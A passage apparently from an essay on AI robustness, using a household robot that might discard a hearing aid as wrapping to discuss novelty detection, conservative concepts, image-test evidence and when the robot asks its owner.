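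This works only if the robot can distinguish devices from packaging. If its features don't separate a hearing aid from a bottle cap, it can't represent the second rule and may have no reason to ask. A conservative concept has the same weakness. If "typical" means typical in colour and shape, the robot may leave the red-lit wrapper on the floor and still throw away the hearing aid.

The image results give some reason to expect these errors, since most of the tested scores rated new classes in ordinary photos as more familiar than redrawn versions of known classes. They don't show how often a robot would make them, since a robot sees many images, can look from another angle and can ask its owner. The red light might also make the robot mistake a toy for a wrapper, in which case stopping would be sensible. Under the cost rule, even a small chance of destroying a hearing aid could justify asking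 the owner.

Image tests also require a known correct label, but a robot learning a goal may recognize an object and still not know what its owner wants. A perfect new-class detector would make the robot stop at the hearing aid, but not at an ordinary wrapper with a phone number written on it.
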